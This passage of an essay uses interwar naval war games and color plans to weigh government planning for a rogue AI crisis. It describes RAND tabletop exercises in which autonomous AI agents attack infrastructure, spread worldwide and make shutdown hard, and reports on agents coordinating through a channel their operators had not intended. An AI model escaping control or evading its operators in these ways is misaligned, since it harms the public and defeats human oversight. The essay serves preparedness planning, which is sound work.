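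The games also produced statistics that the college used to advise the Navy on ship design. When the Navy asked in 1930 how to design its next carriers, the college's president replied with figures on how players had used carriers that year. When the Navy asked whether heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes, the college found that most of the torpedoes in the games were still on board when the ship sank, and advised against carrying them.

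Students probably learned most about supply. A game for the class of 1929 called for landing about 450,000 men in the Philippines, with 1.75 million tons of Army supplies. The students drew up schedules for 470 support ships, including 137 oil tankers, and sketched armored landing craft. Critiques of the 1933 game urged the Navy to make refueling at sea routine, six years before it authorized trials.

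Nearly all of this came from games against Japan. Cruisers are a partial exception, since Friedman's book has a section on "Three Years of Red-Blue Warfare" between British (Red) and American (Blue) cruisers.

### What the games got wrong

The officers wanted a Trafalgar, one great fleet battle that would decide the war, but they never got one in the Pacific war. Vlahos writes that this is why the big battles of 1944 disappointed them, even though they won. Games against Britain probably encouraged the hope, since two-thirds of the simulated clashes between battleship lines were against the Royal Navy. But they were not the only cause, because Friedman describes each year's biggest game as leading up to a great battle with the Japanese fleet.

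Submarines got too little attention in the Newport games. About 3 percent of the rules dealt with them, and American players were reluctant to let them sink merchant ships without warning, partly for fear of hitting British ones. A couple of games suggested that submarines operating under such limits would not survive long. Officers at Newport also played only five tactical games against Germany and Italy, all in 1940 and 1941, although the Navy was about to spend years protecting convoys from German submarines in the Atlantic.

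The criticism that the games underrated air power is weaker. Aircraft took up a quarter of the rules, nearly three times as much as gunfire. The rules did treat aircraft largely as support, used to find the enemy and spot for the battleships' guns. But Spruance, who had specialized in cruisers, learned enough about aircraft to command carriers, and Halsey left the college determined to get aviation training.

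Players understood the enemy less than any other part of the games. Friedman said that the students who took the Japanese side "played as Americans." Lectures were not much help. In 1915 Lyman Cotton, a former naval attaché in Tokyo, told the college that the Japanese lacked originality and initiative, and Vlahos found lecturers repeating much the same list of traits in 1939. Friedman thinks the games were less prejudiced, and says that their entry on Japanese "racial characteristics" came down to fanatical bravery. Either way, twenty years of games about Japan taught officers much more about its islands than about its people. The kamikaze attacks, the one surprise that Nimitz admitted, depended on what Japanese pilots were willing to do.

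The games' effect is also hard to judge because no similar navy went without them. Friedman's nearest comparison is Britain's naval college, where students in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game. He thinks the Royal Navy's record in the air was generally undistinguished. But the Royal Air Force had controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, which would have held the navy back however many games its officers played.

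Japan, which lost the war, also ran war games. Wong describes how Admiral Matome Ugaki, directing the Japanese games before the Battle of Midway in 1942, overruled umpires who had ruled two Japanese carriers sunk, and put one of them back into play. The story has become a standard warning against rigged games. Wong also cites the analyst Peter Perla, who defends Ugaki and argues that the worse mistake came later. The danger of an American ambush from the north had come up in the game, and Ugaki had repeated the warning, but the officers running the operation ignored it. After the war, one Japanese admiral told American interrogators that the umpires of the earlier Pearl Harbor games had favored their own side. The winners praised their games and the losers complained about theirs, as we would expect regardless of how good the games were.

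The games probably helped American officers, and the 1933 report is good evidence that playing them changed at least one important decision, but the evidence does not show that the United States won the war because of them.

### What carries over from an improbable enemy

Students used the same rules, the same form of estimate and the same way of writing orders whether they were fighting Britain or Japan, so they practiced these skills whoever the enemy was. Logel thinks this common training helped wartime commanders understand one another. Practice in working with the other service also carries over, since soldiers and sailors who had to agree on how to take Halifax were learning how to agree on other landings.

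Halstead, in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, finds that most of the German army's war games before 1914 trained officers on varied situations and did not rehearse its real plans. One exercise in 1905 sent seven-eighths of the army east against Russia and treated the Dutch and Belgians as friendly. An unreal scenario was also safer if it leaked, which is partly why a much later American training plan was about fighting zombies. Halstead points out that training on unreal scenarios has limits, since these well-trained officers went on to fight the failed campaign of 1914.

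Logistics carries over from one scenario to another less easily than it might seem. The arithmetic of fuel and shipping is the same in any war, but students only worked hard at it when the scenario forced them to. In their games, they fought the British off Nova Scotia or in the Caribbean, fairly near American ports. Manila is 4,767 nautical miles from Honolulu, and that distance made them count tankers. A government that wants to train officials on an unlikely crisis should therefore choose the crisis for the work it would make them do. An exercise about a rogue AI that officials can switch off in an afternoon would teach them very little about keeping hospitals and banks running for a month without their usual computers.

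Knowledge of one enemy does not carry over to another. An officer who knew the range of British guns knew nothing more about Japanese torpedoes. When the German army tested its plan to attack France in 1940, Lieutenant Colonel Ulrich Liss, a specialist in Western armies, played the French commander. He correctly predicted that the commander would react slowly to an attack through the Ardennes. Nobody knows a rogue AI as well as Liss knew the French army. Whoever plays one in an exercise will probably play it as a clever person, much as the students at Newport played Japan as Americans would. Many tabletop exercises have no opposing player.

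False lessons from a game also carry over easily into real planning. In 1905 the British army played a game about sending troops to Belgium. Its organizers assumed that Germany would invade only after months of war with France, and with a small force. Nothing in the game tested this assumption, but Halstead describes how it became part of British strategy and took years to remove. More than a century later, a British defense ministry handbook credited the same game with foreseeing Germany's invasion plan, although the organizers had written an invasion into the scenario. Officials who spend a day on an exercise in which an AI takes two weeks to spread may likewise remember that figure as a fact they learned. The organizers could make this less likely by changing the figure each time they run the exercise.

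## What exercises on rogue AI have shown

In spring 2025 RAND began asking small groups of officials and policy analysts to manage an imaginary rogue AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario over two months. Each run was a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through their response to an event. It lasted two hours, required no preparation and had 11 to 14 players. They acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the Cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the President in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

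In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is behind them. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents, programs that do long tasks on their own, carried out the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

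### Whom to blame

The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that players saw these options as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it to cooperate closely.

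This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the color plans, because the Joint Board organized them by enemy. An American officer in 1930 who heard that war had broken out with Britain would have known which plan to open. RAND's players would have had to choose between a China plan and a rogue AI plan when they knew least about the attack, and the wrong choice could have started a war.

Players therefore looked for no-regret measures, steps worth taking whatever the cause of the crisis turned out to be. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and working out how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Some of these measures could still do harm, whoever the attacker is. Isolating a data center, for example, might cut off a hospital that relies on it.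 The players recognized that emergency measures in general carry this risk, and asked for estimates of the economic and social damage their own decisions would do.

### What to switch off

In all four runs, players doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown of robots, vehicles and industrial control systems. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors and found they needed much more detail. Private companies would have to do much of the shutdown work, and some of the machines might come from foreign manufacturers. A few players proposed building physical off switches into the machines, in case the attacker had taken over the software. In two runs, players raised concerns about how such switches would affect security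 and civil rights.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. RAND has examined that extreme countermeasure in a separate study. All four groups also wanted a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy suspect machines. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response.

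The players also wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis, and they believed that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. On April 8, 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran another simulation in Washington, about a possible loss of control at an AI company. In its account, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), an attendee named Peter Huang remarks that there is "no plan, no manual" for such events, but adds that it seems impossible to write one that covers all the possible threats.

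### How much the four runs prove

The players' wish for a plan is weaker evidence than it looks. People who face a disaster with no preparation or plan will nearly always say they want a plan. RAND also designed the exercises partly to find out which "playbooks" players thought the government should write, and the notetakers recorded needs that players only implied. Joel Predd, who co-wrote the report, had already called for contingency plans in a published paper.

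The difficulty of shutting systems down is better evidence, because players ran into it while trying to act. They may have been wrong about what the government could do, since a real committee would have staff who might know of a list the players didn't. Also, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, including nine junior analysts among the 12 players in the third run. But all 11 players in the fourth run were current or former government officials, and they had the same doubts about a shutdown.

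RAND invited the players, mostly for their work on AI or national security, so their views may not be typical of the officials who would handle a real crisis. The exercise may also have changed their views. RAND's "Day After" format comes from its earlier studies of nuclear proliferation, and RAND used it for cyberwar in the 1990s. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) found that players took the danger far more seriously as they learned about it and debated it. Those players may simply have become better informed, but spending two hours in a vivid disaster scenario could also make people worry about an unlikely disaster.

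The script was a bigger limitation, because the agents spread between the two turns whatever the players had recommended. No group could learn whether its first decisions had been good. Many players concluded that the United States might be almost unable to respond to a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues connect this conclusion with how far the agents had spread, which RAND's designers had decided beforehand. An official who remembers only the conclusion would mistake part of the script for a finding, as later readers of the British army's 1905 game did.

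RAND has proposed giving players in later runs ready-made playbooks and asking them to find faults in them. That would be a more useful test, especially if other groups faced the same scenario without a playbook.

### Newer exercises

Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios in a series about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Two later RAND reports are about people misusing AI. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

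*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with more senior players, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior government officials acted as a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with an AI model that the government had funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost whatever influence it had gained over the first developer. Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they should have been responding. Afterwards they wanted a trigger, an agreed threshold that would put a plan into effect.

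The European officials also wanted their own experts to assess AI models, because they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Players in Robot Insurgency and in another RAND scenario, about a race with China to build artificial general intelligence, had asked for something similar. A request that comes up in three such different crises is probably worth acting on, though RAND helped design all three.

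Other government exercises have mostly involved a familiar enemy or present-day threats. In June 2024, an American cybersecurity agency brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to practice sharing information about an AI-related incident. An official said the exercise dealt with "threats we are seeing now", according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In April 2026, 14 technology executives spent half a day at the Pentagon on a scenario meant to speed up the Army's use of AI agents in cyberdefense, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure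 during a Taiwan crisis.

Governments may hold other exercises in secret, but rogue AI is still an awkward subject for an official to raise.

### The companies' own exercises

AI companies seem less embarrassed by the subject. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* on October 9 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The attacker might be a criminal using an available model or a swarm of rogue agents that escaped a company's test environment.

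An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. The American planners of the 1920s attached similar disclaimers to Red-Orange, but they did think their war improbable. For the companies, these exercises are closer to Plan Orange than to Plan Red, because Curi writes that many leading AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and many industry insiders told her to expect one within six to 12 months.

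Much of this planning is about politics. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November 2026 elections and move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster. They mainly educated members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that would follow. Company engineers may also practice stopping a runaway system, and OpenAI's statement is also consistent with that. But RAND's players needed the companies' help to understand the rogue agents and switch machines off. If the companies and the government rehearse separately, neither will find out whether that help would arrive in time.

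### Two hours and a school year

The war colleges used games to train officers for later command, whereas RAND uses them mainly to find out what the government lacks.

| | RAND's Robot Insurgency | Naval War College, between the wars |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours | Most of a school year |
| Players | 50 people across four runs | Class after class of officers, many of whom later held high command |
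| Before play | A briefing | A written estimate of the situation |
| Opponent | None | Another team trying to win |
| Results of decisions | Written in advance | Worked out by umpires from detailed rules |
| Afterwards | A report on common themes | A critique, and sometimes changes to the war plan |

Girven's 52 runs added up to about 1,400 player hours. One student in the Naval War College's class of 1932 would have passed that total by himself if he spent five hours on each of his 304 days of war games.

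RAND had good reasons to limit its exercises to two hours. Nobody knows which kinds of expertise would matter most in an AI crisis, and a short format lets many busy people try the same problem. Each new group may notice something the others missed. But the players leave just after discovering what they do not know, without a chance to try again.

A longer course for Cabinet members would not solve this, because they have little time and may be out of office within a few years, whereas Nimitz took over the Pacific Fleet 18 years after he left Newport. An AI program would get more from training career officials, along with engineers from AI companies, data centers and power grids, who could play the exercises together for several weeks a year. Some of them should then move into the office that writes the plan, as war college graduates did.

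Britain may soon have such an office. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that the government had committed £115 million to two programs, one of which would build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The office's staff could play the same scenario repeatedly and later act as umpires.

The umpires at Newport could write rules because they knew roughly how many shells would sink a cruiser. To write rules for an AI game, umpires would need to know how quickly agents copy themselves, how long it takes to isolate a data center, and how many copies survive. A government can find out how long isolating a data center takes by practicing it. Recent incidents offer some clues about the rest. Narayan described one in which hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not intended. But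 he also said that all these incidents began in testing or development environments and that good existing security would almost certainly have prevented them. We can therefore learn less from them about an agent that could get past good security.

The program would also need an opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a security institute at George Mason University, describes a war game in which NATO defense attachés faced an AI system playing Russia. Experts on Russia then judged whether it had behaved plausibly. An AI system could play a rogue AI in the same way, but no expert could judge its plausibility, and it might just imitate a villain from science fiction. A team of security researchers, limited to what AI agents have done in tests, might be a better choice. Even a poor opponent would react to the players' moves. If they isolated one data center, it could move its copies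 to another, and they would need a new plan.

Players should also do some of the real planning work, as the students at Newport did with their shipping schedules. RAND's players asked for a list of what to unplug, but two hours was too short to make one. A class with several weeks could make the list for one region by finding out who owns each data center, whom to call outside working hours, and which hospitals would lose their records if it were shut down. The next class could then try using the list against an opponent and correct any errors.

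## What a standing plan costs to keep

In September 1936 Colonel Walter Krueger, the new head of the Army's War Plans Division, picked four recent jobs to show his superiors what the division did. According to *The War Plans Division*, three concerned replacing airplanes at overseas bases, light artillery in Hawaii, and airfields in Alaska. Only the fourth was about war planning, specifically the procedure for writing plans. The list shows how much other work a planning office had, though because Krueger chose the jobs as examples, it doesn't show how his officers divided their time.

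### Planners' time

The division's dozen officers cost the Army little in pay, but more were hard to find. In June 1940 the Joint Board approved Rainbow 4, one of the plans that replaced the colors. According to *Developments in 1941*, a later chapter of Cline's history, the division had too few people to write the Army's detailed plans for Rainbow 4, so it borrowed nine officers who were free because the Army War College had closed. By the eve of Pearl Harbor the division had grown to 48 officers, but its chief, General Leonard Gerow, never caught up with the work. He wanted officers who needed little training, but the rest of the growing army wanted them too.

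Officers also moved on. Eleven men headed the division between 1921 and the end of 1940, an average of about 21 months each. War Plan Red took more than four years to write, so the work had to continue through a change of chief.

Plans for unlikely wars, such as Red, were probably not the main burden. Blue, the plan for general readiness, took the most staff work. A government that set up an AI planning office today would have the same trouble finding staff, because it also needs the people who understand both advanced AI and emergencies to test new models and investigate incidents. Their salaries would understate the burden of planning because they don't account for the other work these people would have done.

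### Revision, and the quarrel over Orange

Skipping revisions saves money, but it may leave a military with an outdated plan when it needs one. In November 2001 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld asked to see the plan for invading Iraq, as Lieutenant Colonel Robert Klein, a planner on the Joint Staff, recounts in *Adaptive Planning* (2007). The military had approved the plan in 1996 and updated it in 1998, but it was essentially a repeat of the 1991 Gulf War, with a slow buildup to a force of 500,000. Rumsfeld thought its assumptions were badly out of date, but it was the only plan available if the President wanted to go to war at once.

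*All According to Plan* (Hammond, Dean and Delts, 2025), an article for the U.S. Army, puts the time needed to update the Iraq war plan at about 16 months. That is also the time between Rumsfeld's review and the invasion in March 2003, so the figure probably includes months when the planners were waiting for political decisions. Even eight months would be too long for most crises.

Revising a plan also reopens old arguments. The Army and Navy disagreed for years about whether Plan Orange should try to save the Philippines. The Navy wanted to advance west across the Pacific. Many Army planners expected the islands to fall before the fleet could arrive, and preferred to hold a line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama. General Stanley Embick called an early dash by the fleet "an act of madness" when he commanded the forts in Manila Bay, and he later led the War Plans Division in 1935 and 1936.

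According to Morton, the joint planners could not agree on a new version in the winter of 1937–38, so the Joint Board gave the job to Embick and an admiral. Their compromise began with a defensive position, followed by the Navy's advance. The garrison in the Philippines still had orders to hold the entrance to Manila Bay. Its own plan, finished in 1941, included nothing about what would happen when its defenses gave way. But Army planners expected the garrison's supplies to run out within about six months, and naval officers thought the fleet would need at least two years to arrive.

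The two services spent months reaching an agreement that left out the hardest question. An AI plan would need the consent of more parties, including intelligence agencies, power companies and AI developers. They could easily agree on a text without specifying who may order a data center to shut down.

### What people do with a plan once it exists

People can also use a plan for purposes its writers never intended. Gleckler (2015), in *Why War Plans, Really?*, an article in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, complains that officials use plans for near-term wars to justify equipment they want years later. Once they have defended a program by pointing out that the war plan calls for it, the plan is hard to amend, because any change might remove the case for the program. The American naval officers of 1919 probably did something similar, using the British fleet partly to argue for more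 ships of their own. An agency that wanted more computers or wider emergency powers could use a rogue AI plan the same way, and would then have a reason to resist evidence that the danger had changed.

Gleckler also warns against treating a plan as a commitment. He describes it as "*a* way, not necessarily *the* way" that a country will use its forces. He also finds that the further people are from writing war plans, the more highly they think of them.

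The best-known example is Germany's Schlieffen Plan, which aimed to defeat France quickly while a smaller force held off Russia. Klein argues that its railway timetables left politicians with almost no time to negotiate in 1914. On August 1 of that year, the Kaiser asked General Helmuth von Moltke to send the whole army east, and Moltke told him it was impossible. Historians disagree about how far the timetables caused the war, since German leaders had other reasons to fight. But in 1913 the German staff had stopped updating its alternative plan for an eastern campaign. This saved some work on a plan that seemed unlikely to be useful, but it left the government with one fewer option in 1914.

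Gleckler points out that when a government keeps several plans, planners who work separately can each count on the same troops. A plan for AI loss of control and a plan for a Chinese cyberattack would probably rely on the same few hundred security engineers, and nobody would notice until both crises happened at once.

### How much detail to buy

The American military now limits these costs by writing some plans in much less detail than others. The U.S. Army War College's *Contingency Plans* describes four levels:

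| Level | Product | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Several possible courses of action, sometimes only as a briefing or memorandum |
| 2 | Base plan | The concept of the operation, the major forces and an expected timeline, normally without annexes |
| 3 | Concept plan | A shortened operation plan, which may need a lot of work before anyone can use it |
| 4 | Operation plan | The full plan, with all annexes, named forces and a schedule for moving them |

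Hammond and colleagues write that a plan takes about 24 to 36 months, which presumably describes the larger ones. A commander's estimate should be much quicker, since staffs in a crisis work out courses of action in days to months. The two middle levels must fall in between, depending on how many annexes and schedules the planners write.

The Pentagon has tried to speed up the full plans. In 2005 Rumsfeld approved a program called Adaptive Planning to replace a 24-month cycle that he found too slow. It promised "living plans", which planners would update as conditions changed, and required a review of the most important ones at least every six months. Twenty years later, Hammond and colleagues reported that the work still took at least as long and that plans were still scattered across Word and PDF files. They were developing planning software, so they had a reason to stress the problem,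 but their account suggests that a large plan is hard to keep current even when regular reviews are required.

Under Rumsfeld's program, the level of detail in a plan depended on its importance and likelihood. War Plan Red would have been hard to place, because it covered the largest war the planners could imagine and one of the least likely. A rogue AI plan is hard to place for the same reason. A full operation plan would also need to list which systems to shut down and in what order, and nobody has yet compiled that information.

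### Plans that only reassure

The costs described so far are those of a plan that would be of some use in the crisis. The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that many disaster plans have no chance of working. He calls them "fantasy documents" and thinks organizations write them to persuade others that a dangerous situation is under control.

His most memorable example is the U.S. Postal Service's plan for nuclear war. The plan set out who would replace officials who had been killed and what transport would carry the mail. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) says that members of Congress asked in the early 1980s who would be left to write or read letters. Oil companies promised to collect 10 million gallons of spilled oil with techniques that were still primitive. The electric company that built a nuclear plant on Long Island wrote a plan to evacuate the area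 after an accident, although it could not be sure that emergency workers would stay at their posts if their own families were in danger.

Clarke argues that planners turn uncertainty into risk. They have no experience of the disaster, so they compare it to one they know. For example, an electric utility that has restored power after many storms bases its plan for a reactor accident on its plan for storms. The comparison makes the accident look like a larger version of a familiar problem. Clarke attributes these plans to demands from regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups, rather than to a few cynical managers.

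Guillén notes that Clarke never quite settled whether such plans do harm. In parts of the book Clarke says they have no effect on how an organization works, and in others he says they make it less vigilant and less interested in prevention. Guillén suspects the second view is right but thinks Clarke needed more evidence for it. Clarke also accepts that realistic planning has reduced the damage from some disasters, so his argument is not a reason to abandon planning.

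War Plan Red is not a good example of a fantasy document. It could not reassure the public, because it was secret for more than 40 years. The planners had recent experience of sending a large army overseas, and they recorded how few of the necessary troops they had. Their worst assumption was that Canada would join the war, but they knew it might declare neutrality. The plan for the garrison in the Philippines is a better candidate. It was written for the war that officers did expect, and it let them keep assigning a mission that many of them thought would end in surrender.

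A rogue AI plan would fit Clarke's description much better than Red does. Nobody has experience of a large loss of control, and voters and legislators would want to hear that someone has a plan. Planners could also copy from plans for a more familiar disaster, a major cyber incident. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a guide and template for the operators of critical American services. Much of it would suit an AI crisis, such as deciding in advance who leads the response and who shares information with whom. But a cyber plan normally assumes that defenders can clean an infected network and keep the attacker out. An AI system that can copy itself and find new weaknesses might return faster than they could clean the network.

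Kotila and colleagues consider writing a plan as important as the document itself, because it shows participants what powers and skills they have. This is a fair answer to Clarke, but only if participants are willing to report what they lack. Reports written after a disaster often leave such gaps out. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many of them exist to prove that someone in authority has "done something". An official report on a tabletop exercise could easily serve the same purpose.

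The simplest protection is to check each promised action against experience. If engineers have disconnected a data center in a drill, the planners can record how long it took. If nobody has tried, they should record that too, so that ministers know which parts of the plan are guesses. RAND's players doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of machines, so a plan that simply assumed a mass shutdown was possible would deserve Clarke's label.

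### A break-even rule

A government can compare these costs with the possible benefits, even if it cannot say how likely the crisis is. It should keep a plan for another year if

**p × L × r + B > C + S**

Here *p* is the probability of the crisis in a given year and *L* is the loss it would cause. The share of that loss which the plan would avert is *r*, measured against what officials would manage by improvising. *B* is the yearly value of training and of reusing the work elsewhere, *C* is the yearly upkeep, and *S* is the expected yearly cost of other people learning about the plan. Rearranging this gives the break-even probability, above which the plan is worth keeping:

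**p = (C + S − B) ÷ (L × r)**

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real AI plan. Suppose a dozen planners cost $250,000 each a year, so C is $3 million a year. Suppose also that a crisis would cause $100 billion of damage and the plan would avert 1 percent of it, or $1 billion. If B and S are both zero, the break-even probability is $3 million divided by $1 billion, which is 0.3 percent a year, or about one crisis in 330 years.

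| Change to the example | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.3% |
| Training and reuse worth $1 million a year | 0.2% |
| Training and reuse worth $3 million a year | 0% |
| Exposure expected to cost $2 million a year | 0.5% |
| Exposure expected to cost $7 million a year | 1% |
| Plan averts only 0.1% of the loss | 3% |

If training and reuse are worth as much as the upkeep, the plan is worth keeping even if the crisis never comes. Cline defends the color plans in roughly this way. The risk of exposure matters just as much but counts against keeping a plan, because one that seriously offended an ally could do harm that far outweighs a dozen salaries.

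The rule also makes some disagreements easier to settle. An official who puts the chance of a crisis at 1 percent a year would keep the plan in the first example. A skeptic who puts the chance at 0.1 percent would drop the plan, since the expected saving is only $1 million a year. But the skeptic should keep it if the training is worth more than $2 million a year, and they can estimate the training's value together without agreeing about AI.

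Weighing a plan's cost against the loss it might avert is much less helpful when the loss is enormous. Someone who includes human extinction in the loss can justify almost any plan with a tiny chance of helping, including a very bad one. It then makes more sense to ask which plan would avert the most loss for the money, and whether any plan would work at all.

A misleading plan makes r negative. Officials who follow it might cut off communications they need, or lose days relying on a shutdown procedure that fails. If a plan with the same upkeep made the loss 1 percent worse, a 0.3 percent chance of the crisis would add $3 million a year to its cost, and a higher chance would strengthen the case for discarding the plan.

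A bad plan can still be worth keeping if the event is unlikely enough. Suppose its training value is $4 million a year and its upkeep is $3 million. Even if following the plan would make the loss from a crisis 1 percent worse, it is worth keeping as long as the chance of that crisis is below 0.1 percent a year. War Plan Red may have been such a plan, a decent exercise that would have gone badly if anyone had tried it. A government that is unsure about the odds of an AI crisis cannot justify keeping a bad plan on these grounds.

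### Why an AI plan ages faster

The value of r falls as a plan gets older. Naval treaties limited the size of Britain's battle fleet, and new battleships took years to build, so an American estimate of the British fleet stayed roughly right for a while. Estimates of what AI systems can do go out of date much sooner.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow about threefold between the six-monthly reviews that the Pentagon wanted for its most important plans, tenfold between yearly reviews,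 and a hundredfold over the two years that a full operation plan can take to write.

The trend itself has changed. In January, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. An official who planned on that figure would have expected a little more than threefold growth in a year, much less than actually occurred.

The newer figure could also be wrong, though probably not by enough to make a yearly review frequent enough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error of that size in the 3.6-month figure would put growth between eightfold and thirteenfold a year. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either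 direction. Planners therefore have a better idea of how fast AI systems are improving than of how capable they are.

Some assumptions in a plan would depend directly on the time horizon of AI systems. Planners might assume, for instance, that a runaway agent would get stuck within a day without human help, and that could be true when they wrote it and false by the next review. But a tenfold increase in the time horizon does not make a system ten times as dangerous. METR's tasks are largely software work, and a model that can finish a week-long programming job may have no tendency to escape anyone's control.

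Other parts of the plan would go out of date no faster than in any other plan. The locations of power lines and the law on emergency powers change slowly, and telephone numbers change when people change jobs. Planners can keep this material in the main document and put their assumptions about AI in a short annex, which they could revise whenever a company releases a much more capable model, without waiting for a scheduled review.

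More frequent reviews cost more, but they may be worth it. Suppose, again for illustration, that yearly reviews cost $3 million a year and the average value of r falls to 0.4 percent, while quarterly reviews cost $5 million a year and keep it at 1 percent. With the same $100 billion loss, the break-even probability is 0.75 percent a year with yearly reviews and 0.5 percent with quarterly reviews.

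The reviewers would also need information that companies do not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to three times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Government planners working from the published version would know that their annex was going out of date quickly, but not which of its assumptions to change.

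## What a plan signals when others learn of it

A foreign government that gets hold of a war plan learns how another country would fight the war but not whether it wants to, because staff officers write much the same document either way. In 1911 President Taft sent about 16,000 troops to Texas for what his government called war games. According to *Pre-war Military Planning (USA)* (Yockelson, 2014), the troops were also preparing for a possible move into Mexico, so a Mexican official who took the exercise for a threat would have been partly right.

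Outsiders therefore judge by how detailed the plan is, how recently someone worked on it, and how much they already trusted the government that wrote it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how these combine:

**odds of hostile intent after = odds before × (chance that a hostile government has such a plan ÷ chance that a cautious one does)**

Suppose, for illustration, that every hostile government has a general plan for war with its neighbor, and so do 80 percent of cautious ones. Learning that a government has such a plan multiplies the odds that it is hostile by only 1.25. Now suppose that 80 percent of hostile governments have a detailed plan that they revised last month, but only 5 percent of cautious ones do. Learning of that plan multiplies the odds by 16.

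| Suspicion beforehand | After news of a general plan | After news of a detailed, recent plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a trusted friend) | 1.2% | 14% |
| 20% (a rival) | 24% | 80% |

The detailed plan makes the rival look guilty, though the friend is still probably innocent. It can also worry people who believe the planners were only being careful. A later president with worse intentions, for example, could have used the American officers' plan for capturing Halifax.

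### Wilson and the plan for war with Germany

Historians question the best-known American story about a plan becoming public, which rests on a recollection by General Tasker Bliss that appeared in print years later. In Bliss's account, President Wilson read in the Baltimore Sun in the autumn of 1915 that the Army's General Staff was preparing for war with Germany. Shaking with anger, he told the acting secretary of war to find out whether this was true and, if it was, to send every officer on the staff out of Washington. Bliss said the acting secretary told the officers to disguise their work, and that they wrote few official studies after that.

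The Army did have such a plan. Roads to the Great War (2025), a history website, dates the formal plan for war with Germany, called Black, to 1913. The plan dealt with German naval attacks on North America and in the Pacific, and did not propose sending an army to Europe. A newspaper reader who learned only that the plan existed could not have known how defensive it was.

In 1916, Congress barred more than half of the General Staff from serving in or near Washington. According to *The General Staff*, a chapter of the Army's official history of the Second World War, this left the country with a staff of 19 officers when Germany had 650, with "tragic consequences" in 1917. The chapter traces the restriction to a feud between the Army's Chief of Staff and its adjutant general, and to an old fear of militarism. Yockelson likewise attributes it to a fear that the Regular Army would become too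 powerful. The leaked plan may have added to that fear, but Congress had enough reasons to act without it.

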